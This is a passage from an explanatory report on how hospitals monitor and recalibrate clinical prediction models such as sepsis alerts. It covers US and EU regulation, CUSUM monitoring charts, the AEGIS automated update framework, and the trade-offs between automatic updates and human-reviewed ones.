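A sepsis alert fails the last two criteria. The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis from patient records and alerts a professional, because such software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. Someone who has to act within minutes is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning.

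The FDA's 2026 guidance is less strict about software that predicts longer-term risks. The 2022 version said software that produces a risk score didn't qualify for the exclusion, according to *FDA loosens the reins*, a commentary by the law firm McDermott, and the 2026 version removed that language. The agency also says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for some software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. One example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

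Another of the FDA's examples estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. It closely resembles the lung transplant model in the study of updating strategies. A company selling such a model might not need FDA clearance or a change control plan, so it could let the software recalibrate itself.

However, automatic updating could weaken its claim to this treatment. To satisfy the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results. After a few automatic corrections, the original validation results no longer describe the model in use. A developer could explain the updating rule and display the current correction, but a doctor would find that harder to review than a fixed formula.

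#### Models that American hospitals build

The four conditions concern what software does, regardless of who made it, so a hospital's own sepsis alert is in principle a device. However, the duty to file a 510(k) applies to companies that introduce devices for commercial distribution, and a hospital that runs its own software does not sell it. Federal registration rules also exempt licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice, but it is doubtful whether this exemption covers a hospital chain with thousands of beds.

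In practice, hospitals have long built and run prediction models without submitting them to the FDA, which has concentrated on products that companies sell. A hospital that automatically recalibrates its own model therefore has little reason to fear FDA action, but the law doesn't clearly permit it. If the hospital started supplying the model to other hospitals, it would look much more like a manufacturer.

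### The end of federal model cards

Until now, another set of federal rules has given American hospitals information about the prediction tools they buy. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026), developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified software have had to disclose detailed "source attributes", also known as a model card. These include how the developer monitors the tool's validity and how often it corrects the tool's performance.

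ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the source attributes and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December, so the old requirements are still formally in force in early December. Developers will still have duties under customer contracts, nondiscrimination laws and, where they apply, FDA rules, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) points out.

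A hospital needs this information to set a threshold sensibly, and will have to ask for it when negotiating the contract. For example, an advertised share of correct alerts means little unless the vendor also discloses how common sepsis was among the test patients.

### Is scrutiny weakest where expertise is scarcest?

Most hospitals that use the lightest rules are not among those with the least expertise. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% used models from the company that supplied their health record system, and 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients. Hospitals were more likely to have checked accuracy if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to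 larger health systems.

A small independent hospital is more likely to run a purchased model that regulators or a vendor have examined but nobody has tested on the hospital's own patients. The main regulatory gap for such a hospital is the choice of threshold. It can choose any setting in the validated range, and it may have no statistician to work out how many septic patients each setting would miss.

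That pattern may not last, because AI agents can now build a model without help from specialists. *Auto-MD-bench* found that these agents usually leave out calibration. A hospital without a statistician could soon have its own self-updating alert, under rules that rely on the hospital to assess itself.

Small hospitals are the least able to spot a bad correction, and they would also get bad corrections most often because they have the least data. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month and a sepsis rate of 2% would have 20 cases, so the 95% margin for a monthly intercept correction would be about ±0.44. For a patient whose real risk is 10%, random variation alone could put the displayed risk between about 7% and 15%.

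The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would let hospitals transfer in-house devices to legally independent institutions if this served public health, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. A university hospital with a good statistics department could then maintain a model for smaller hospitals nearby, though it would still have to check each correction against each hospital's patients.

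The proposal would also reduce hospitals' duty to inform the authorities, and it may drop the condition that no equivalent device is on the market. Law firms disagree about which devices the second change covers. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission's proposal to amend the MDR* links it particularly to laboratory tests, while Bristows' *European Commission proposes dramatic simplification overhaul* describes it as covering medical devices generally. If Bristows is right, a hospital could replace a certified alert with its own self-updating one without having to show that its patients needed it.

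## How does scheduled recalibration with human review work?

A computer can fit a correction in seconds. Most of the work in scheduled recalibration is finding out why the predictions went wrong, testing the correction on other patients, and deciding whether the resulting change in alerts is acceptable.

### Raising an alarm

Monitoring starts with the model's inputs, because they are available immediately. A hospital can track missing values, average test results and alerts per day long before it knows which patients had sepsis. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. If the outcome takes a long time to observe, they suggest also tracking an earlier one, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

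Once outcomes are known, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can check the predictions one patient at a time. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, studies the version that hospitals use to monitor deaths after surgery. Let π be a patient's predicted risk, and let y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. To detect a change that multiplies the odds of the outcome by Q, the chart gives patient i the score

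W_i = y_i · ln Q − ln(1 − π_i + Q · π_i)

and adds it to a running total that can't fall below zero:

C_i = max(0, C_(i−1) + W_i)

The alarm sounds when C passes a limit, h. With Q = 2, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% adds 0.64 to C if sepsis develops and subtracts 0.05 if it doesn't. At a predicted risk of 20%, the figures are 0.51 and 0.18, so a sepsis case adds more to C when the predicted risk was lower. A second chart with Q = ½ monitors for a fall in risk.

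A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. In Wittenberg's data, from heart surgery at a British hospital, a limit of 4.54 gives one false alarm per 7,500 patients on average and detects a doubling of the odds after about 209 patients. At roughly 1,100 operations a year, that means one false alarm in nearly seven years and a detection delay of about ten weeks.

The imaginary sepsis hospital sees 7,500 patients in about three weeks, so it needs a higher limit. If every patient has a predicted risk of 5% and the real rate falls to 2%, the chart for falling risk would behave roughly as follows.

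| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in noticing the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 25 days | 1 day |
| 8.4 | 5 years | 2 days |

Doubling the limit adds one day to the detection delay and removes nearly all the false alarms. The delay is counted from when outcomes are known, and it would be somewhat longer with a realistic mix of risks. A hospital a tenth the size that also accepted one false alarm every five years would take about two weeks to notice.

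The limit needs checking when the patients change, even if the predictions are still right. With an artificial high-risk population, Wittenberg's chart gave a false alarm every 4,342 patients instead of every 7,500. A hospital also shouldn't aim to eliminate false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for clinical risk models, points out that a limit that very rarely triggers an alarm leaves a failing model scoring patients for longer, and recommends weighing that harm against the work of investigating false alarms.

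Charts like this can also be tuned to detect the errors that recalibration corrects. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM for detecting a shift or a scaling of the log-odds, which a new intercept and slope correct. For staff who find such charts hard to read, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, mark the alarms on a simpler graph of observed minus expected events. After sepsis became rarer, the imaginary hospital's graph would fall by about 190 in a month, because the old model would predict about 390 cases and only 200 would occur.

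### Setting the review dates

Alarms are weakest against slow drift. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) detected a gradually expanding shift in 96% of runs, but only after 1,919 observations on average. It can also raise an alarm because calibration has improved. In *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024), Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues combine continuous monitoring with two other triggers for a review: a fixed schedule, and events such as a safety incident or a new clinical procedure. The scheduled reviews can be frequent at first and less frequent once the hospital knows how fast its model drifts.

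The Department of Veterans Affairs' risk score barely drifted before 2020, then lost calibration during the pandemic. It would have needed both alarms and scheduled reviews. Kolla and colleagues recommend regular audits together with real-time warnings to users.

The number of outcome events limits how often a correction is worth making. Estimating a new intercept to within 0.2 in log-odds takes about 100 events, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. Testing it on separate patients takes about 100 more.

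| Model | Events per month | Time to collect 200 events | Delay before an outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, imaginary hospital | 200 | 1 month | Days |
| Sepsis alert, hospital a tenth the size | 20 | 10 months | Days |
| US lung transplant model | 20 | 10 months | 1 year |

A long delay doesn't prevent frequent corrections, but it makes each one out of date.

Higher clinical risk is a reason to check a model more often, but it doesn't speed up the collection of outcomes needed to recalibrate it. A small hospital can review its sepsis alert every month and recalibrate it once a year, or pool its data with similar hospitals. If monitoring shows signs of serious harm in the meantime, suspending the alert is safer than recalibrating it on 20 cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise proposes weekly or monthly reviews of signals such as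 alert rates and clinicians' overrides, with extra reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance or software updates.

### Finding the cause

An alarm at the sepsis hospital shows that there were fewer recorded cases than predicted, which could have several explanations. Feng and Phillips's team suggest a cause-and-effect diagram, a standard tool in hospital quality work that groups possible causes under headings and helps a team to work through them. For this alarm, the main possibilities are these:

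| Cause | Sign to look for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An interface is losing diagnoses | The laboratory counts more cases than the software received | Repair the feed and restore the records |
| Staff use a new definition of sepsis | The rate changes on the date of the new policy | Decide which condition the alert should predict |
| Alerts prompt treatment that prevents sepsis | The rate falls mainly among flagged patients | Estimate the risk without treatment |
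| Sepsis has become rarer | The odds fall by a similar proportion at every level of risk | Correct the intercept |

Recalibration is the right response only in the last row, but the software would fit a plausible correction in all four rows. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly treats retraining as an option after an investigation, not as an automatic response to every shift.

The outcome data may also need to be protected from the model's influence. Feng and Phillips's team describe an update to a delirium model for intensive care in which the people assessing patients could not see the model's predictions. Diagnosing delirium depends partly on judgement, so seeing a high score might have swayed the diagnosis.

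### Fitting and testing the correction

Suppose the investigation confirms that sepsis has become rarer. Simple updates work better with small samples, so the statistician adjusts the intercept first, adds a slope adjustment only if it improves predictions for other patients, and considers retraining last.

The hospital can fit the correction on the first half of the month, which has 5,000 patients and 100 cases, and get a shift of about −0.95, give or take 0.2. The hospital then tests the correction on the second half, where the old model predicts about 195 cases and the corrected model predicts about 100. The actual number is 100. Splitting the month by date is better than splitting it at random, because the correction will be used on later patients.

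Even if the correction calibrates the model well, it cuts alerts from 1,140 a month to 543 unless the threshold is also lowered, and the system then misses more septic patients. The reviewers should see the figures with and without a lower threshold, since that choice affects patients much more than the fit statistics do.

Subgroup checks are necessary but often unreliable because they use too few cases. In a test set of 100 cases, a group that makes up a tenth has only ten. The hospital can combine subgroup results from successive reviews until there are enough. The trial protocol *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, for a model of glucose-monitor use in Omani children, includes a committee review of subgroups every six months. If the committee finds a meaningful disparity, the team will pause the model's outputs for that group during recalibration,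 and the committee will advise on whether to resume.

### Running the new version silently

In a silent test, the new version scores live patients alongside the old one, but staff see only the old version's alerts. This reveals faults that tests on stored data can miss, such as a live feed that uses different units.

If a programmer adds 0.95 to every patient's log-odds instead of subtracting it, the new version will produce about 72 alerts a day instead of the expected 18 or so, and the hospital can see the mistake without waiting for diagnoses. For an intercept correction, a week of silent running is probably enough to check the software. Retraining needs longer, because the new version may flag different patients and the hospital has to wait for their outcomes.

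Silent running can't show how staff will respond to the new alerts. It also doesn't remove feedback loops, because the old version's alerts still prompt treatment.

### Who reviews, and what can they refuse?

Feng and Phillips's team want hospitals to set up permanent units for this work, bringing together clinicians, statisticians, IT staff and administrators. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model and a board that can pause, recalibrate or retire it. One workable division of the review is:

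| Reviewer | Evidence | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Calibration before and after, with margins of error; number of events | The correction is too uncertain, or a simpler one would do |
| Ward doctor or nurse | Alerts per shift, missed cases, share of alerts that are correct | The trade between missed sepsis and false alerts is unacceptable |
| Data engineer | Checks of the data feed, coding changes, silent-test records | The outcomes are incomplete or the software misreads live data |
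| Manufacturer's quality manager | Test results and version records | The change goes beyond what the regulator has authorised |

A hospital can stop using a purchased model that performs badly, but Hellmeier and colleagues argue that only the manufacturer can retune it, because retuning has regulatory consequences and requires technical access. Three of the four authors have ties to a device company, x-cardiac, but any hospital with proprietary software faces this problem. Similarly, under guidance from the NHS, the UK's public health service, the developer is legally responsible for keeping a device safe, and the organisations that use it should watch for drift.

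The manufacturer can also learn from many hospitals at once, but it then judges its own product. Feng and Phillips's team favours independent monitoring because of this conflict of interest. A hospital should therefore at least receive the test results for its own patients and be able to refuse the update.

### A decision or a signature?

A reviewer can approve every update without exercising any judgment. Human review adds little more than a delay and a named approver if the reviewer sees only a pass result from the software, has ten minutes to decide, and must justify any refusal to the manufacturer.

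To make a decision, reviewers need the option to keep the present version, choose another threshold or suspend the alert, and they need to know what each option would mean for patients. Under scheduled recalibration, the old version has to stay in place if nobody responds, because an update that goes live unless someone objects by a deadline is an automatic update with a veto.

*ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a framework for AI agents that coordinate care, in which some agents check others and a near-zero rejection rate calls for immediate investigation. The same rule could apply to human reviewers, although a committee might reject few proposals because earlier tests had already removed the bad ones.

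A better check would be to occasionally give reviewers a deliberately flawed proposal. The hospital could delete half the sepsis diagnoses from a copy of the data, let the software fit its usual correction, and see whether the reviewers ask why cases have halved. Over-trust is a realistic concern, since Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* reports that a pilot found more uncritical acceptance of AI results at one site than at others. Leeds had radiologists regularly compare their own interpretations with the AI's, and a recalibration committee could similarly form a view of the raw figures before seeing the software's recommendation.

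### Release and rollback

An approved correction gets a new version number, and the hospital stores that number with every score so that it can later work out why an alert did or didn't fire. The record should also include the data period, the test results, and who approved the change and why. A useful notice to the ward would say that alerts will fall from about 38 a day to 18, that a score of 20% will now appear as about 9%, and whom to call if something looks wrong.

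The hospital then monitors alert counts from the first day and calibration as outcomes arrive, restarting the CUSUM at zero with the new predictions. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* adds that, before deployment, the monitoring plan should name the people responsible and the criteria for rollback. Setting the criteria early helps because most people are reluctant to reverse a change they recently approved.

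Rolling back restores a version that the hospital already found to be miscalibrated. This is sensible if the new version is worse, as with the sign error. But if a laboratory has changed its equipment, both versions may be wrong, and it is safer to suspend the alert until someone fixes the inputs.

In 2022, Feng and Phillips's team found that real updates to clinical models had mostly been improvised and done only once. Some organisations have since built more regular systems. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes a platform that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee developed to monitor AI across the whole hospital. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that the Vanderbilt team also stresses revalidating models locally.

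*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a release process for a different kind of AI, an agent that works inside the patient record system. Controlled experiments had to support each change before release. The agent's median quality score rose by about 11 percentage points over seven versions, and the share of user feedback that reported errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0% over three months. The process was workable in a live clinical system, but fixing a new agent's early faults is easier than deciding whether a mature sepsis alert has drifted.

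### How much of the cycle can software run?

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, automated most of the cycle for models that retrain on new data. Their framework has three modules:

- The data module assigns each patient to a dataset. A fixed "golden" set serves only for testing. Each new batch first tests the current model and then joins the training data.
- The monitoring module calculates performance, fairness and drift, and keeps a history of the results.
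- The decision module applies preset rules to the candidate model and separately checks whether the model already in use is still safe.

In the sepsis experiment, the software applies its rules to each candidate model in order. It rejects a candidate whose sensitivity is below 0.65. It sends a candidate to clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66, if specificity is below 0.60, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version. If between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or a fairness or explainability check raises a concern, it gives conditional approval, which requires closer monitoring. Otherwise it approves the candidate. A separate alarm sounds if the released model performs badly on the new batch or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

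The researchers used records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital and kept 4,067 for the golden set. They retrained the model ten times, first on ordinary data and then on batches designed to trigger each decision.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary patients from the same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | Approve |
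| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean data from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extremely distorted values | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean data from the first hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted values and diagnoses | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject, with alarm |

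The framework caught the disastrous model in round 10. Its separate alarm is also a good idea, because the model in use may be failing even when no acceptable replacement exists. But a careful reviewer would question some of the decisions in the table. In round 8, the software approved a candidate whose sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference. Under the stated rule, that candidate should have gone to clinical review, as the round 7 candidate did for a smaller fall.

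In round 9, the false-alert rate was 14.4% of patients without sepsis, more than double the 6.7% at the start. If 8.8% of the golden set had sepsis, as in the first training data, the new version would catch about 36 more septic patients than the original and raise about 285 more false alerts. That may be a good trade, but the new version passed the approval rules without any comparison of the two.

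The drift rules also have a gap. A batch in which 80% of inputs had shifted would be above the range for conditional approval but below the level for an alarm, so a candidate that passed the other checks would get unconditional approval. In this experiment, every batch was also added to the training data regardless of the decision. After round 10, corrupted records made up 51% of the data for the next model.

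The AUROC stayed between 0.912 and 0.924, even in round 10, so the models ranked patients almost equally well. The main change was in the operating point, because the software chose a new alert threshold at each retraining, aiming for 75% sensitivity on the training data. A statistician who saw those figures would probably have examined the threshold and the diagnoses before discarding the model. The criteria for approval did not include calibration.

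The second experiment used brain scans and more natural changes in the data. The model outlined tumours and was graded by Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with an expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. The software rejected the first two versions because they scored below the floor of 0.676. It then approved five in a row, two of them with alarms, and the last of these scored 0.742. The five later versions scored between 0.698 and 0.723, above the floor but below the released version, so the software rejected them.

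By then the new scans came from patients who had not yet had surgery, while the golden set contained only scans taken after treatment. Keeping the old version was right if the hospital still mainly treated patients like those in the golden set, but if its patients had changed for good, the test measured performance on the wrong group. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues that fixed cases also can't show whether an AI system that judges other AI is reliable on current patients, so clinicians need to review new cases as well.

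Under AEGIS, people set the limits in advance, check the diagnoses in a sample of cases, investigate alarms and decide the cases sent to clinical review. Only one of the 11 sepsis rounds required that review. If approved versions went live by themselves, AEGIS would be a system for automatic updates within preset limits. Afdideh and colleagues regard AEGIS as compatible with the kind of committee oversight used at Duke Health, a US hospital system, but did not measure how much staff time the combination would take.

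A hospital that wanted scheduled recalibration could keep nearly all of this system and change how it handles decisions. The software could reject a candidate version on its own, because a rejection leaves the current version in place. An approval would only put the candidate on the agenda for the next human review.

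## What is gained and lost by waiting for a human?

Waiting for approval leaves patients with a miscalibrated model for longer, and it protects them only if reviewers notice faults that the software's own tests miss. In a hypothetical hospital with 500 sepsis cases a month, correcting one episode of drift two months sooner would prevent as many missed cases as a badly faulty update would cause in one month. Whether waiting is better depends mainly on how often the software changes a model that has nothing wrong with it and how well reviewers catch faults.

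### Three ways to release a correction

A middle course between automatic release and scheduled review is for software to release small corrections itself and hold larger ones for a person to review.

| | Automatic release | Scheduled review | Automatic release within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks after outcomes arrive | Weeks or months | Fast for small drift, slow for large |
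| Error detection | Tests before release, monitoring after | Tests, plus a person who may know about a broken data feed | A person sees only the large corrections |
| Accountability | The manufacturer answers for the updating rule | A named person approved the change | Depends on the size of the change |
| Traceability | A full log of changes, without reasons | Fewer versions, with reasons | Reasons for large changes only |
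| Staff cost | Monitoring and investigating alarms | The same, plus every review | In between |
| Stability for clinicians | Frequent small changes | Occasional changes with notice | Small changes often, large ones with notice |
| Fairness across sites | Reaches hospitals without reviewers, but small ones get noisy corrections | Depends on local staff | Reaches the same hospitals, with less noise |

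A reviewer's signature doesn't settle who is liable. According to Lee and colleagues, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive presumes a product defective if the manufacturer can't show adequate documentation or diligence after release. The directive also expands manufacturers' duties to update their products, so a company could face claims for leaving a drifted model alone as well as for correcting it badly. American courts decide liability case by case.

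Software can record what changed more reliably than a committee can. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, argue that it should be possible to reproduce any output from its inputs and the product version. This is easy if software logs every intercept. But the log won't show why sepsis seemed to become rarer, which a reviewer who has looked into it can explain.

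The staff time needed for review grows with the number of models. If one review took 40 hours of staff time, monthly reviews of a single model would take 480 hours a year, or about a quarter of a full-time job. A hospital with 20 models would need more than five full-time staff.

### The price of delay and the price of a fault

Suppose prevalence at the imaginary hospital is 5% again, which means 500 sepsis cases a month. The alert catches 80% of them until drift makes the model underestimate risk and sensitivity falls to 70%, so the alert misses 50 more cases a month. An automatic correction after two weeks would limit the additional missed cases to 25, while a reviewed correction after two and a half months would allow 125, which is 100 more.

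Now suppose the automatic update is faulty and cuts sensitivity to 60%. Until someone catches the fault, the alert misses 100 more cases a month than the original model did.

Let p be the probability that an update is faulty, and D the number of months before the hospital notices and restores the previous version. That version still has the drift, so the hospital must then wait for the reviewed correction anyway. If D is no more than two months, a faulty update leads to 125 + 50D missed cases in total, compared with 25 for a good one. If reviewers never approve a faulty update, the two approaches break even when:

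25(1 − p) + (125 + 50D)p = 125, which gives p = 2 / (2 + D)

Automatic release looks very safe in this case because the faulty version replaces one that was already performing badly. But software that updates every month also changes the model when it doesn't need correcting. If only one update in twelve responds to real drift, each of the other eleven can turn a good model into a bad one, with a loss of 100D cases. The break-even probability then falls to 2 / (2 + 23D).

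| Time to catch a faulty update | Break-even probability if software updates only after real drift | Break-even probability per update if software updates monthly and drift occurs once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 89% | 26% |
| 2 weeks | 80% | 15% |
| 1 month | 67% | 8% |
| 2 months | 50% | 4% |

The number of unnecessary updates therefore matters more than anything else in the calculation. Starting from the 15% in the table's second row, other assumptions move the answer as follows:

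- If a reviewed correction takes one month instead of two and a half, the break-even probability falls to 4%.
- If drift costs 25 cases a month instead of 50, it falls to 8%.
- If real drift occurs twice a year, it rises to 27%.
- If reviewers approve half of the faulty updates, it rises to about 30%.

A missed alert isn't always a missed diagnosis, since doctors find many cases of sepsis themselves. This doesn't change the break-even point if doctors catch the same share of cases whether the model missed them because of drift or because of a faulty update. The calculation also ignores false alerts and assumes that recalibration fully restores sensitivity.

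We don't know how often real updates do this much harm. In Sunaryono's tests, a simple acceptance rule let through many updates that did not improve the model, but such an update would not necessarily cause the model to miss 100 more septic patients a month.

How long it takes to catch a fault depends on its cause. The hospital has about 115 sepsis cases a week. The alert would normally miss 23 of them, and a faulty version with 60% sensitivity would miss 46, far outside normal variation. But if the fault arose because an interface lost 70% of the diagnoses, only about 14 missed cases would appear in that week's records. The number of missed cases would seem to have fallen, and calibration would look perfect. To find the fault, someone would have to check the share of recorded cases the alert missed, which would have doubled from 20% to 40%.

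### Do reviewers catch faulty updates?

There appears to be no published experiment in which people had to approve or reject a mix of sound and faulty recalibrations of a clinical model. The nearest evidence comes from studies of clinicians judging AI advice about individual patients, and the results vary widely.

The most encouraging results are from a simulated intensive care ward in London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 physicians each treat six mannequin patients with sepsis. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made a third of them unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them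 out, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted. A nurse following a script then tried to change some of the physicians' minds, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If reviewers of model updates behaved the same way and five of every 100 proposals were faulty, they would stop about four of the five faulty ones and 28 of the 95 good ones. If a needed correction waited another month as a result, the hospital would miss 50 more cases.

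The study probably overstates how well human review works. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate, and the physicians were under no time pressure. They had also committed to their own doses before seeing the AI's, whereas a committee member usually sees the proposed correction first.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A committee that has approved a long run of good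 updates is in much the same position as these readers were after the first ten suggestions.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography study, reports a smaller effect. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students).

The break-even probability depends heavily on the share of faulty updates that reviewers catch. With monthly updates and two weeks to catch a fault, it is 15% if reviewers catch every faulty update. If they catch 83%, like the physicians in London, it is 18%, or 20% after allowing for the good corrections they would delay by a month. If they catch 45%, like the most experienced mammogram readers, it is 33%. If they catch 20%, like the inexperienced readers, it is about 75%, because review that weak does little more than delay updates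 by two months.

An experiment in business forecasting is closer to the task of choosing between models. In *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) gave almost 700 people, including professional forecasters, a choice of four models and showed them each model's forecasts on a graph. The participants' choices performed at least as well as an algorithm's, and the participants avoided the worst model more often than the algorithm did. Combining the human and statistical choices worked better than either alone. This is a good argument for giving reviewers plots of the predictions as well as a test result, though sales figures are easier to judge by eye than the risk of sepsis.

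Research on ordinary software gives less support to formal approval. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, reports no evidence that formal external review is associated with fewer failed changes, but does link it to slower delivery. sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on software engineering, quotes a British financial regulator's review of about a million technology changes at firms it oversees. Approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. The wiki concludes that such a board filters out no risk. That goes too far, because the prospect of review may stop people from proposing bad changes, but the figures do undermine the assumption that having a board is enough to make changes safer.

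Human review probably adds most when the reviewer has information the software lacks, for example that the laboratory recently replaced an interface. A reviewer who has only the statistics available to the software is unlikely to improve on a well-designed test.

### When the alert changes under the nurse's hands

Clinicians learn from experience how far to trust an alert, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. A doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients a month apart and get different answers, with no guarantee that the newer answer is better.

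Updating a model to make it more accurate can make a human-AI team perform worse. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), online workers labelled objects as defective or not with advice from an AI system. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the system with one that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. When the new system made mistakes that workers didn't expect from their experience with the old one, team performance fell. Hatherley notes that such teams recover as users adjust, but users may never have time to adjust if the model changes every night.

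Users may also fail to notice that a model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to match historical photographs using one of two face-recognition models, then to say whether the model had changed since their previous attempt. They were right 48.87% of the time, about as good as guessing, even though the old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20. The participants were members of the public, but they knew that the model might change, which a busy nurse might not know.

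Recalibration disrupts users less than retraining because it keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk. If the alert threshold stays fixed, a correction that raises everyone's predicted risk keeps every existing alert and adds new ones, while one that lowers it removes alerts that staff may have come to rely on. Whether a correction adds or removes alerts can help determine if it needs human review.

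### The case against waiting

The best argument for automatic release is that many models would otherwise never be corrected. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-authorised AI medical devices had reported an update with new data. They describe repeat approval as slow and expensive, especially for small companies, and blame it for leaving obsolete systems in use. In July 2023, only seven of the 35 European notified bodies on one tracking list offered an audit within a year. The 2% figure suggests that manufacturers seldom corrected their models, but it doesn't prove that patients were harmed, since many of the devices were new and some may not have drifted.

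In the invented example, if a hospital never recalibrates, the drifted alert misses 600 extra cases in a year, compared with 25 if software corrects it after two weeks. Faulty updates would have to be live for almost six months of that year before automatic release did more harm than never recalibrating.

Simulations also show that cautious approval can lower a model's average sensitivity. In one scenario from Feng and colleagues' study of approval policies, every proposed update improved sensitivity and specificity by 4 percentage points. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.790 when every update went live immediately, 0.753 under the policy with a strict error budget and 0.682 with no updates. In the scenario where proposals alternately worsened and improved, approving everything still gave a higher average than keeping the original model (0.762 versus 0.697), but the policy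 with the error budget did better (0.787).

However, most of the delay in scheduled review comes from waiting for the next meeting. A committee that meets every quarter may spend an hour on a correction that has waited ten weeks. If an alarm brought the reviewers together and they finished within a month of the drift, the loss from waiting would be 25 cases instead of 100. Approval by a regulator or notified body can take far longer than the hospital's own review, but having a human in the loop doesn't cause that delay.

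Automatic release still requires staff to investigate when the software reaches a limit or the number of alerts jumps. Lee and colleagues point out that this work requires good data, monitoring systems and clear lines of escalation, which well-resourced hospitals are better able to provide. A hospital without enough staff to approve one correction a month may also lack the staff to notice when an automatic correction is faulty.

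The manufacturer or a hospital network could review corrections for many small hospitals at once. But if it sent a faulty update to 100 hospitals the size of the imaginary one, the update would cause 10,000 more missed cases in a month. Releasing each update to a few sites first would limit the damage.

Local updates avoid that common failure but make quality less even. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, warn that copies of a model that learn at different sites come to perform differently, so a patient's quality of care may depend on which hospital they go to. Every copy needs its own monitoring, and the more copies there are, the more likely it is that at least one fails badly. If each of 100 copies has an independent 1% chance of serious failure per year, the yearly chance of at least one such failure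 is 63%. But keeping all copies identical can mean worse care for particular groups of patients, so Hatherley and Sparrow don't conclude that they should be. The fairer aim is for every hospital's predictions to be well calibrated, even if the corrections differ.

### Small corrections automatic, large ones reviewed

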